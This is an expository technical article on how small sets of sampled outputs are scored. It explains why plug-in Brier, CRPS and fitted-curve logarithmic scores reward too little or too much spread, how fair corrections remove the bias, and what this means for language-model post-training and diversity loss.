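# Scoring Sampled Model Outputs Without Rewarding Loss of Diversity

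## How a set of samples becomes a score

A generator is any model that produces outputs by random sampling, so the same input can give different outputs on different runs. Examples include a weather model that forecasters start many times from slightly different conditions, and a language model, which picks each next word at random according to a list of probabilities. For a fixed input, a generator defines a probability distribution over outputs. People rarely see that distribution, so they judge the generator by scoring an ensemble, which is a finite set of m samples for the same input. Meteorologists have developed a lot of theory about such scores. Developers of language models now face the same problem, because they also train and test their models on small groups of samples.

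Suppose it rains on seven in ten days like tomorrow, and nobody can know more than that about whether it will rain. Two generators each answer the question "Will it rain tomorrow?" ten times. The constant generator always outputs "rain". The varied generator outputs "rain" with probability 0.7 on each independent draw, so a typical set holds seven "rain" and three "dry". The constant generator is better if only the accuracy of a single answer matters, since its answers are right 70% of the time, compared with 58% for the varied generator. But as a statement of the chance of rain, the varied generator is exactly right and the constant one is badly overconfident. A score meant to measure how well the answers represent that chance should therefore rank the varied generator higher. Whether the usual scores do so depends on how many answers are collected.

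### From probabilities to samples

The theory of scoring is settled for forecasts that state a probability explicitly. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score when the forecast equals the true distribution, so forecasters gain nothing by reporting a probability higher or lower than the one they believe. Three such rules appear below, and lower scores are better for all of them.

The Brier score is the squared error of a probability p for an event, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

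(p − y)²

With several categories, Ferro et al. (2008) write it as the sum of these squared errors over the categories. The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened:

−log p(y)

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) handles numbers such as temperatures. It compares F(z), the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, with what happened, and adds up the squared gaps over all z:

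∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise.

An ensemble does not state probabilities, so the simplest way to score it is a plug-in score, which treats the sample frequencies as the generator's probabilities. If seven of ten samples are "rain", the probability of rain is taken to be 0.7. This works directly for the Brier score and the CRPS. It works badly for the logarithmic score, because an outcome that appears in none of the samples gets probability zero, and the penalty is infinite if that outcome occurs. *Ensemble forecasts*, a documentation page for the forecast-evaluation software scoringrules, notes that the logarithmic score generally needs extra assumptions about the distribution at values where there are no samples.

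The Brier score and the CRPS look unrelated, but both have the form

E d(X, y) − ½ E d(X, X′)

where E means the average, X and X′ are two independent draws from the generator, and d is a distance. If d is the absolute difference between two numbers, the formula gives the CRPS. If d is 0 for matching answers and 1 for different ones, it gives the Brier score for a yes-or-no event (for several categories, half the sum above). Not every distance yields a proper score, but these two do, and so does ordinary straight-line distance between points in space. The first term charges the generator for landing far from the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, and it is needed: without it, the best policy would be to output one central guess every time.

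### The sample paired with itself

The problem with the plug-in score comes entirely from its second term, which measures the spread between ensemble members. Suppose three members forecast 2, 4 and 9 degrees and the outcome is 5. The average distance to the outcome is (3 + 1 + 4)/3, or 2.67. The plug-in score calculates the spread by averaging over all nine ordered pairs of members. Six are pairs of different members, with distances 2, 7 and 5 each counted twice, for a total of 28. The other three pair a member with itself, at distance zero. Dividing 28 by nine gives a spread of 3.11, while dividing by the six pairs of different members gives 4.67. Subtracting half the spread from the average distance gives a plug-in score of 2.67 − 1.56 = 1.11, and a score without self-pairs of 2.67 − 2.33 = 0.33.

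The general case goes the same way. Among m² ordered pairs, m are self-pairs at distance zero, and the remaining m(m − 1) have an average distance of E d(X, X′) in expectation. The plug-in estimate of the spread is therefore too small on average by a factor of (m − 1)/m. Half of this estimate enters the score with a minus sign, so the expected plug-in score equals

E d(X, y) − ½ E d(X, X′) + E d(X, X′)/(2m)

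The last term is a penalty that the proper score does not contain. It is proportional to how much the generator's answers vary, so it is zero for a generator that always gives the same answer. For the varied rain generator, two independent answers differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the penalty is 0.42/(2m) = 0.21/m.

| Number of answers, m | Constant generator, plug-in | Varied generator, plug-in | Varied generator, self-pairs removed |
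|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.420 | undefined |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.315 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.280 | 0.210 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.212 | 0.210 |

These are expected Brier scores. The plug-in score ranks the two generators correctly with ten answers, but with only one or two it ranks the generator that never predicts the outcome seen on three days in ten higher.

Dividing the sum of distances by m(m − 1) instead of m² fixes this and gives a fair score, meaning one whose expected value is best when the samples come from the same distribution as the outcome. Ferro developed the theory of such scores for independent samples in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*. In *Ensemble-Size-Dependence of Deep-Learning Post-Processing Methods*, Roberts (2026) notes that the plug-in CRPS rewards overconfident forecasts, but that the corrected CRPS is no longer fair when the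 samples depend on one another.

### The set as issued, and the distribution behind it

The plug-in score of 0.315 correctly measures the loss from a small sample for someone who gets two answers from the varied generator and reads the shares as probabilities. In 42% of cases, that person gets one "rain" and one "dry" and acts on a 50% chance of rain. In another 9%, both answers are "dry", and the person acts on a chance of zero. With only two answers, the person would on average do slightly better using the constant generator.

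A plug-in score is suited to evaluating a set of samples as issued, while a fair score is suited to evaluating the distribution they came from. A fair score is right only on average over many cases, so it can give strange results for a single set. With two members, for example, the fair CRPS is zero, the best possible value, whenever the outcome falls between them, even if one forecast is 0 degrees and the other 40.

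People who must act on the samples they have, without access to the generator, need a score for the set itself, so scoringrules uses the plug-in version by default. Ferro considers it typically inappropriate to read an ensemble this way, because forecasters mostly intend its members as a sample of what could happen. Taken literally, the plug-in reading also gives zero probability to any temperature above the highest member. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) calls for a correction when comparing systems with different ensemble sizes or when evaluating the underlying distribution.

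Training scores should usually evaluate the distribution rather than the particular set of samples, because an update changes the generator's probabilities and the samples that produced it are discarded. If the score penalizes variety, the generator learns to vary less, and its outputs remain less varied when someone later draws a hundred samples. However, if a product will always use exactly k outputs, the developer may want to score the quality of the set. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct, is a score of that kind.

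### Post-training and groups of rollouts

Language models first learn to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of example answers. Often the model then learns from comparisons between answers, either through a separate reward model or directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, called rollouts. A reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and the update makes high-scoring rollouts more probable.

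Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for this last step. For each prompt it samples a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, and gives rollout i the advantage

A_i = r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. If three of eight rollouts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.375. Each correct rollout then gets an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. The original method also divides these values by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one.

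This subtraction, called group centring, prevents a developer from rewarding a whole set by giving every rollout the same score. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) proves that even if the score is fair, the mean equals each reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The developer has to split the score into a separate amount for each rollout, which can reintroduce the self-pair. The paper shows that if a rollout is counted when estimating how common its own answer is, training gets an extra push towards a higher collision probability, the chance that two independent samples are the same. A leave-one-out estimate, which uses only the other rollouts in the group, removes that push, although centring brings back a small one.

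Standard post-training can narrow a model even without any of this. When training maximizes reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model, the optimal model gives each response its base-model probability multiplied by exp(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the reward, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses this result to explain how small differences in reward become large differences in probability. If two responses are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one gets 73% of their combined probability at β = 10 and more than 99% at β = 50.

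With rewards for correctness, by contrast, a model earns the same reward whether it always gives one correct solution or spreads its probability over all correct solutions, as Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) observe in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. Chance then determines which solutions training favors. A solution that is already more probable appears more often among the rollouts, so it is reinforced more and becomes even more probable. A solution with a probability far below one over the group size hardly ever appears, so it is rarely reinforced.

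### How much narrowing researchers have measured

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) provided the early reference point in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs from models with 7 billion parameters. Summaries from models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback were clearly less varied than those from supervised fine-tuning on measures of wording and meaning, but not on a measure of logical contradiction. Initial tests on instruction following showed no meaningful difference in diversity.

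*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks diversity across the training stages of Olmo 3, an open model family. It samples 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measures the average distance in meaning between outputs. The final "Think" model kept 38% of the base model's diversity and the final "Instruct" model 34%. Nearly all of Think's loss came during supervised fine-tuning, on examples from only two teacher models. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%, which suggests that reinforcement learning does not in itself cause a large loss. Some of the loss is also welcome, because wrong answers add variety. Among correct outputs alone, 38% of the drop remained on one coding benchmark, compared with 83% on an instruction-following benchmark.

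Average distance between outputs supplies only the second half of the score formula. It can show that outputs became more alike, but not how alike they should be. The lack of such a baseline also weakens a result from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended queries and found an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that answers to the same prompt resemble one another even when they express different ideas, because 20% to 32% of such pairs also exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some effect remains. But neither paper collected human answers for comparison, and *Artificial Hivemind* did not compare models before and after post-training.

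The cleanest evidence comes from tasks where the right amount of variety is known. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked gpt-4o, now an old model, for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100. It returned 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When the prompt specified A with probability 0.7 and B with 0.3, all 200 calls returned A, although the model described the distribution correctly in a single call. They also tracked the open model OLMo-2 through post-training, measuring its total variation distance from the target distributions, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. The distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. In three other families of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each instruction-tuned model was further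 from the targets than its own base. The base models didn't sample reliably either, so post-training seems to worsen an existing fault.

A model's samples can also be too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, divided each model's collision probability by that of human respondents, so a ratio of 1 means the model repeats answers as often as people do. Before fine-tuning, three of four instruction-tuned models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on three large social surveys. On programming problems, where the comparison used similarity between solutions instead of exact matches, the four models' initial ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with some models too varied and others too uniform. Fine-tuning on more human answers moved both the high and low ratios towards 1.

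## The Brier score of a small ensemble

The bias of plug-in scores is easiest to study with a yes-or-no event, because one number, the probability of answering "yes", describes the whole generator. Ferro begins with an ensemble of one and an event that happens with probability 1/4. A generator that always answers "no" has an average Brier score of 1/4. A generator that answers "yes" at random with probability 1/4 matches the event's true frequency, but its average score is 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. As in the rain example, the generator with the right distribution gets a worse (higher) score than one that never varies.

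### How far the optimum moves

Let q be the probability of the event, p the generator's probability of answering "yes", and i the number of "yes" answers among m independent samples. The plug-in score is (i/m − y)², where y is again the outcome, 1 or 0. The share i/m has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/m, so its square averages p² + p(1 − p)/m. Expanding the score and averaging over samples and outcomes gives

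p² + p(1 − p)/m − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q) + p(1 − p)/m

On the right, (p − q)² is the generator's error and q(1 − q) is the unpredictability of the event itself, which no generator can reduce. The remainder, p(1 − p)/m, is the penalty on variety. It is largest at p = 1/2 and vanishes at 0 and 1, so it pulls the best p away from q and towards the nearer extreme. Setting the derivative to zero shows how far:

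2(p − q) + (1 − 2p)/m = 0, so p = (2mq − 1) / (2(m − 1))

If the formula gives a value below 0, the optimum is 0, and if it gives a value above 1, the optimum is 1. For q = 0.25 the formula gives 0 with two samples, 0.17 with four and 0.21 with eight, matching the values Ferro reports.

The gap between q and this optimum is (1/2 − q)/(m − 1). It is zero when q = 1/2 and matters most for rare events, where it can be as large as q. If q = 0.1 and m = 10, the optimum is 1/18, or about 0.056, so the best-scoring generator predicts the event little more than half as often as it occurs. When q is 1/(2m) or less, the best-scoring generator never predicts the event. *Ensemble verification and extreme events* (Ferro, 2017) gives an example exactly at that threshold, with 50 members and an event that happens 1% of the time.

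This distortion improves the expected score only slightly. With ten samples and q = 0.1, the score goes from 0.0990 to 0.0972, a difference that a comparison of two forecasting systems could easily miss. The distortion is more likely to affect training, because an optimizer can accumulate a slight average advantage over a very large number of cases. The optimum also depends on m. As *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* points out, anyone who tunes a system with a score biased in this way must retune it whenever the ensemble size changes.

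### Subtracting the penalty

For a yes-or-no event, removing the self-pairs amounts to subtracting an estimate of the penalty, calculated from the ensemble itself. The result is the adjusted Brier score:

(i/m − y)² − i(m − i) / (m²(m − 1))

The product i(m − i) is the number of pairs with one "yes" and one "no". Each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs disagrees with probability 2p(1 − p), so the subtracted term averages p(1 − p)/m, which equals the penalty. The expected adjusted score is therefore (p − q)² + q(1 − q) for every m ≥ 2, and it is lowest at p = q.

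For four members the individual scores are:

| "Yes" answers | No event, plug-in | No event, adjusted | Event, plug-in | Event, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.563 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula is older than the idea of a fair score. Meteorologists first wanted to know how many members to run and how to compare systems that ran different numbers. In 2007 Ferro derived an unbiased estimate of the Brier score that an ensemble would get with any other number of members. Ferro uses it in *The effect of ensemble size on verification measures for binary-event forecasts* to compare a five-member system with a nine-member one. In *On the effect of ensemble size*, Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008) extended the estimate to several categories and to the CRPS. Later, in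 *Three recommendations for evaluating climate predictions*, Fricker, Ferro and Stephenson (2013) asked which scores would give a forecaster no reason to wish they had issued a different forecast. They called such scores fair and recognized that the existing adjustment met the requirement. In 2014 Ferro worked out which other scores are fair.

*Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models* (Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner, 2022) arrives at the same correction in machine learning, for a generator that an evaluator can sample but not inspect. The paper shows that for a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, the plug-in squared error always favours a model with a smaller chance of heads, and that subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance removes this bias.

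### Which scores are fair

Ferro formally defines a score as fair if its expected value, taken over both the ensemble and the outcome, is best at p = q for every possible q. The score is strictly fair if no other p gives an equally good expected value.

The definition assumes that the members are random draws. Fricker and colleagues explain that no score can give a forecaster a reason to draw at random, because a forecaster with a given belief can calculate the expected score of every possible set of members and always issue the best one. With q = 0.25 and four members, for example, always issuing exactly one "yes" gives an expected adjusted score of 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, which is better than the average of 0.1875 from random draws with p = 0.25. If the generator has to sample, a fair score can be used to find the best distribution to sample from.

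Ferro's Theorem 1 covers scores that depend only on the number of "yes" answers and the outcome. Write s(i, y) for the score of an ensemble with i "yes" answers. The score is fair if, for every i from 0 to m,

(m − i) [s(i + 1, 0) − s(i, 0)] = i [s(i − 1, 1) − s(i, 1)]

and if an extra "yes" never improves the score when the event fails to happen. (Terms with fewer than 0 or more than m "yes" answers have weight zero.) The left side is a weighted cost of one more "yes" when there is no event, and the right side is a weighted benefit of a "yes" when there is one. Ferro obtains the equation by requiring the expected score to be flat at p = q for every q, so every fair score of this kind must satisfy it. The plug-in score already fails at i = 0, where the left side is m × 1/m² = 1/m and the right side is zero.

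Many scores satisfy the conditions, which leave m + 1 numbers free. It is natural to also require that the score treat "yes" and "no" alike, and that it equal 0 for a unanimous correct ensemble and 1 for a unanimous wrong one. These requirements leave only the adjusted Brier score for ensembles of two or three members, and one free number for ensembles of four.

Every fair score in this family gives an ensemble with one false alarm the same score as a perfect one, as the table shows, because at i = 0 the equation reduces to s(1, 0) = s(0, 0). The same holds for a single "no" when the event happens. Suppose q = 0.01 and a generator with p = q gives ten answers. It produces exactly one false alarm in about 9% of cases, while the event happens and at least one member predicts it in only 0.1% of cases. If the score penalized the lone false alarm, then for a rare enough event those penalties would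 outweigh all the rewards for successful predictions, and the generator would score better by never answering "yes". A fair score removes that incentive, but it can't distinguish some clearly different ensembles case by case.

A single sample allows no useful fair score. Let a be the expected score for answering "yes" and b the expected score for answering "no", given q. A generator that answers "yes" with probability p then expects pa + (1 − p)b, which is a straight line in p. The best p is therefore 0 or 1 unless a and b are equal, and if they are equal for every q, the score ignores the answer. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, in general, samples can give an unbiased estimate of an expected score only if it is a polynomial in the generator's probabilities, of degree no greater than the number of samples. The Brier score contains p², so it needs two samples from the generator and one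 outcome.

Ferro and colleagues give a correction that works with one member. It multiplies the plug-in score by m/(m + 1), but it assumes that the forecasts are already reliable. In the opening example, it halves both scores. The random generator's 3/8 becomes 3/16, which is the correct value for a generator with p = q, but the constant generator's 1/4 becomes 1/8, which is still the better score.

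For several categories, Ferro treats each category as its own yes-or-no event and adds the scores, since a sum of fair scores is fair. The summed adjusted Brier score simplifies to

1 + (share of sample pairs that match) − 2 × (share of samples that equal the outcome)

The share of sample pairs that match is an unbiased estimate of the collision probability. The calculation uses only outputs that appear in the sample, so a handful of samples is enough for a proper comparison, as Frongillo and colleagues point out, even when the possible outputs are all sentences up to some length. But being right on average is a weak guarantee in that case, because most small sets would contain no matches, either among the samples or with the observed output.

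The plug-in version again favours concentration. With K categories, its optimum moves each probability q_k to

q_k + (q_k − 1/K)/(m − 1)

as long as none of these values is negative. Common categories gain and rare ones lose. With four samples and true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the optimum is 0.69, 0.29 and 0.02. A uniform distribution stays where it is.

### Samples that depend on each other

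Suppose a generator gives two answers and the second always contradicts the first. Every ensemble then has one "yes" and one "no", and its adjusted Brier score is (1/2 − y)² − 1/4 = 0. The generator gets a perfect score in every case, even though its answers contain no information about the event. The adjusted score isn't fair here because the two answers aren't independent.

Independence here means that the samples are independent for a given input. If a model's probabilities are wrong for a question, its samples may all be wrong, but that is an error in p and the score treats it correctly. Separate calls to a fixed language model with the same prompt, each with fresh randomness, satisfy the assumption. Ten answers listed in a single response generally don't, because the model conditions each answer on the earlier ones. Roberts found a similar problem in weather forecasting systems that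 adjust ensemble members jointly.

Ferro extends the definition to exchangeable members, which may depend on one another but whose order carries no information. Each member has the same probability p of being "yes", and a score is fair if its expectation is best at p = q. Now let every pair of members have correlation c. Two members disagree with probability 2(1 − c)p(1 − p), and the expected adjusted Brier score becomes

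(p − q)² + q(1 − q) + c p(1 − p)

This is the plug-in formula with c in place of 1/m, so a correlation of 0.1 distorts the adjusted score as much as having only ten independent samples distorts the plug-in score. For q = 0.1, the optimum is again about 0.056. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the formula doesn't depend on m. A negative correlation has the opposite effect and rewards too much variety.

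If c is known and doesn't change with p, multiplying the subtracted term by 1 + cm/(1 − c) restores fairness. But Ferro also describes a form of dependence that no correction can handle, in which two members are both "yes" with probability p raised to some fixed power other than 2. The only fair scores in that case are those that ignore the ensemble. Estimating the dependence from the ensemble being evaluated also makes the score unfair. Since forecasters rarely state how their members depend on one another, Ferro suggests choosing the score according to how people will use the ensemble, and evaluating it as a random sample if they will treat it as one.

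### When the correction changes a ranking

The correction may change very little in practice. When Ferro compared seasonal rainfall forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and Météo-France, the adjusted Brier scores were typically about 5% lower than the originals, and the ranking was usually the same. Where the ranking changed, the difference between the two systems' scores was small relative to its standard error.

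The average correction is the mean of p(1 − p)/m over cases, so two ensembles of equal size get different corrections only if one varies more than the other. The difference can't exceed 1/(4m), which is 0.005 for 50 members, 0.03 for eight and 0.125 for two. The correction reverses a ranking only if the more varied generator's plug-in score is worse by less than this difference. That is unlikely for two large ensembles with similar spread, but much more likely when comparing a model before and after post-training with a few samples per prompt, since post-training can change the spread a great deal.

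Unequal ensemble sizes can reverse a ranking even between generators with similar spread. For an event with q = 0.25, five samples from a generator with p = 0.25 have an expected plug-in score of 0.225, while nine samples from a generator with p = 1/3 have 0.219. Lower is better, so the less accurate generator scores better because it has more samples. A baseline that states its probability directly has an even larger advantage, because it is scored like an infinitely large ensemble. Ferro and colleagues recount earlier work showing that, for this reason alone, a small ensemble with real skill can look worse than a forecast that repeats the long-run frequencies.

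The correction can't change a ranking when the sampled frequency is the target rather than the forecast, because it is then the same for every competitor. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates methods for predicting how often a language model will answer a question correctly. If the true rate is μ and the evaluator estimates it from k answers, sampling error adds the same μ(1 − μ)/k to the expected squared error of any prediction made without seeing those answers. Subtracting this term gives a better estimate of each method's error.

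Some forecasters reject the correction on purpose. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learning weather model, uses the plug-in Brier score because its aim is to evaluate the probabilities from an ensemble of a specific finite size. Ferro's 2007 estimate also allows a developer to test at one size and report the score for another. To estimate the plug-in score at M members from an ensemble of m, the developer subtracts

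(M − m) / (M(m − 1)) × (i/m)(1 − i/m)

from the observed plug-in score and averages over cases. An infinite M gives the adjusted score, and M = m leaves the plug-in score unchanged. A developer who tests with ten samples but will give users the vote shares from only three can set M = 3, in which case the formula adds to the score, since three samples represent the generator less precisely than ten.

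## CRPS and the logarithmic score: opposite errors from the same samples

Scoring a forecast of a number, such as a temperature, from a small ensemble distorts which spread scores best. The plug-in CRPS favours generators that vary too little, while the logarithmic score, calculated from a normal (bell-shaped) curve fitted to the same samples, favours generators that vary too much.

### Why the CRPS favours too little spread

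For samples x₁ to x_m and outcome y, the plug-in CRPS is

(1/m) Σ_i |x_i − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j|

The fair CRPS leaves the self-pairs out of the second average:

(1/m) Σ_i |x_i − y| − (1/(2m(m − 1))) Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j|

The software library called scores calculates the plug-in version by default and the fair one on request. Its tutorial, *Continuous Ranked Probability Score (CRPS) for Ensembles*, uses ten temperature forecasts between 1.2 and 5.0 and an outcome of 4.5. The average distance to the outcome is 1.61 and the double sum is 99.8. The second term is therefore 99.8/200 = 0.499 in the plug-in version and 99.8/180 = 0.554 in the fair one, so the scores are 1.111 and 1.056.

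A 5% difference on one forecast looks harmless, but it changes which generator scores best. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the generator draws from a normal distribution with the same centre and standard deviation s. The difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal, and its variance is the sum of theirs. The average size of a normal quantity centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. So

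E|X − y| = √(2/π) × √(s² + σ²)

E|X − X′| = √(2/π) × √2 s

On average, the plug-in score shrinks the second quantity by the factor c = 1 − 1/m, because it counts the self-pairs. Its expected value is therefore

√(2/π) × [√(s² + σ²) − cs/√2]

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s/√(s² + σ²) = c/√2, and solving for the ratio of forecast spread to true spread gives

s/σ = c / √(2 − c²)

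For two, four and eight samples, the ratio is 0.38, 0.63 and 0.79, matching the values Ferro reports. With one sample, c is 0, so the best generator doesn't vary at all. When m is large, the ratio falls short of 1 by about 2/m, or 4% for fifty samples. With the fair score, c is 1 and the ratio is 1 for any m of at least two.

With two samples, a generator with the correct spread has an expected plug-in score of 0.846σ, while one with 38% of that spread has a better score, 0.746σ. With eight samples, the expected score is 0.635σ for the correct spread and 0.627σ for a spread that is a fifth too narrow, an improvement of only about 1%.

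Ferro cites a result by Bröcker that the plug-in CRPS suits forecasts whose members are placed at fixed quantiles of the outcome distribution rather than drawn at random. The quantile levels are (i − ½)/m for i from 1 to m. With two members, these are the 25th and 75th percentiles, 0.67σ on either side of the centre, and the pair has an expected plug-in score of 0.636σ. Random draws are rarely spaced this well, and a generator that can only draw at random reduces the penalty for bad spacing by narrowing its distribution.

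### Why a fitted curve favours too much spread

The logarithmic score needs a probability density at the outcome, which a list of samples does not supply. A common solution is to fit a normal curve with the ensemble's mean μ̂ and variance σ̂², where the variance is the sum of squared deviations divided by m − 1. The score is then

½ log 2π + ½ log σ̂² + (y − μ̂)²/(2σ̂²)

Siegert, Ferro and colleagues (2019), in *The ensemble-adjusted Ignorance Score for forecasts issued as normal distributions*, derived the expected value of the logarithmic score, also called the Ignorance Score, for independent draws from a normal distribution. The estimates μ̂ and σ̂² are both right on average, but the score divides by σ̂², and the average of 1/σ̂² is larger than 1/s² by the factor (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five members.

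The excess comes from ensembles whose members happen to fall close together. If the fitted curve has a third of the true standard deviation, the last term rises from 0.5 to 4.5 for an outcome one true standard deviation from the curve's centre. The middle term falls by only log 3, or about 1.1.

Dropping everything that doesn't depend on s, the expected score is

log s + ½ × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × σ²/s²

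This is smallest at

s/σ = √((m − 1)/(m − 3))

The two scores therefore favour the following ratios of forecast spread to true spread:

| Samples, m | Plug-in CRPS | Logarithmic score of fitted normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | none (expected score is infinite) |
| 4 | 0.63 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 1.06 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The two scores also penalize a wrong spread differently when the forecast distribution is known exactly. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is 0.81 for a spread half the true size and 0.32 for one twice the true size. Under the CRPS, the penalties are 0.046σ for half and 0.092σ for twice. In a small ensemble, the apparent spread varies by chance. The logarithmic score gives very large penalties to ensembles that happen to be narrow, so a wider generator is safer. The CRPS penalizes them much less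 severely, and its sampling penalty, E|X − X′|/(2m), grows in proportion to the generator's spread, which favors a narrower generator.

Both scores are proper when a forecaster states a full distribution, so choosing a proper score doesn't protect a developer from this problem. Someone who tunes a generator on five samples per case could end up with about half or twice the true variance, depending only on which score they use.

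### Correcting the fitted curve

Siegert and colleagues remove the bias by shrinking the squared-error term and subtracting a constant:

½ log 2π + ½ log σ̂² + ½ × (m − 3)/(m − 1) × (y − μ̂)²/σ̂² − k_m

Here k_m = ½[ψ((m − 1)/2) − log((m − 1)/2) + 1/m], and ψ is the digamma function, which standard statistical software provides. The constant depends only on the number of members, so it affects comparisons between ensembles of different sizes but can't change a ranking at equal size. The factor (m − 3)/(m − 1) moves the optimum back to s = σ. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* shows that, to a first approximation, this factor also makes the corrected score vary less than the original for a given outcome.

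Siegert and colleagues also derived a version that estimates the score an ensemble would get with a different number of members. They tested it on thirty years of forecasts of European summer temperature. A ten-member ensemble scored 0.91, worse than the 0.87 of a baseline that issued the thirty observed temperatures as its forecast every year. Adjusted to 41 members, the ensemble's score was 0.74, close to the 0.76 scored by a separate set of 41 members from the same system. The standard errors were between 0.11 and 0.22, so this test illustrates the adjustment but can't show that the forecasts beat the baseline.

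A much larger test used an experimental 200-member ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), with about a million pairs of forecasts and outcomes for each variable and forecast range. Before correction, four-member ensembles scored up to nearly 2 units worse than 200-member ones. Afterwards, the difference was below 0.1. The correction worked even though 38% of the wind forecasts and 64% of the temperature forecasts failed a normality test at the 5% level. For strongly skewed or heavy-tailed ensembles, the four-member scores remained somewhat too high.

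Leutbecher and Baran (2024), in *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score*, extended the correction to forecasts of several variables at once, where the fitted curve has a mean for each variable and a matrix of variances and covariances. For m members and p variables, the shrinking factor becomes (m − p − 2)/(m − 1). Their formula implies that, without the correction, the best-scoring generator has the right correlations but multiplies every standard deviation by

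√((m − 1)/(m − p − 2))

With twenty members, this is 1.06 for one variable and 1.78 for twelve. The expected score exists only if m is greater than p + 2. For a large ensemble with the correct distribution, the bias is about p(p + 3)/(4m), so it grows roughly with the square of the number of variables. Leutbecher and Baran tested the correction on ECMWF forecasts of up to twelve variables, with 8 to 100 members, and found that corrected scores from different ensemble sizes were very close. The method is impractical for a map with thousands of grid points because it would need thousands of members.

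### Scoring variables together

The CRPS extends to vectors without fitting a curve. The energy score replaces the absolute difference between two numbers with the straight-line distance between two vectors:

(1/m) Σ_i ‖x_i − y‖ − (1/(2m²)) Σ_i Σ_j ‖x_i − x_j‖

The energy score has the same self-pair problem, and dividing the double sum by 2m(m − 1) again gives a fair score. scoringrules describes both the fair and plug-in versions. Not everyone knows about the fair version. In *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching*, Landry, Monteleoni and Charantonis (2025) wrote that to their knowledge nobody had proposed a multivariate equivalent of the fair CRPS, and they used the plug-in energy score.

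They trained a model that turns coarse weather forecasts into temperatures and wind gusts at 122 European weather stations, and scored it with different numbers of samples. For a generator with exactly the right distribution, the expected plug-in score with m samples is proportional to 1 + 1/m. Compared with 51 samples, the model's energy score was 4.3% worse with 16 samples (the formula predicts 4.2%), 1.2% worse with 32 (1.1%), 1.2% better with 128 (1.2%) and 1.6% better with 256 (1.5%). Nearly all of the apparent improvement from 16 to 256 samples therefore comes from self-pairs making up a smaller share of all pairs. With two and four samples, the score was 90% and 28% worse, more than the predicted 47% and 23%.

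Averaging separate scores for each variable is simpler but misses a form of collapse. Suppose the temperature errors at two stations are independent, each with standard deviation 1. A generator gets both spreads right but always gives the two stations the same error. Its CRPS at each station is 0.564, the same as for a perfect generator. But it never produces a case with one station too warm and the other too cold, and it overstates how much the average of the two can vary.

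*A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* (2026) accordingly classes the CRPS averaged over grid points as a non-spatial score. In *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) point out that models trained on this average can be accurate at each point but inconsistent across the map, and tend to have too little fine-scale variation. They add a second CRPS term that compares the strength of variation at different spatial scales.

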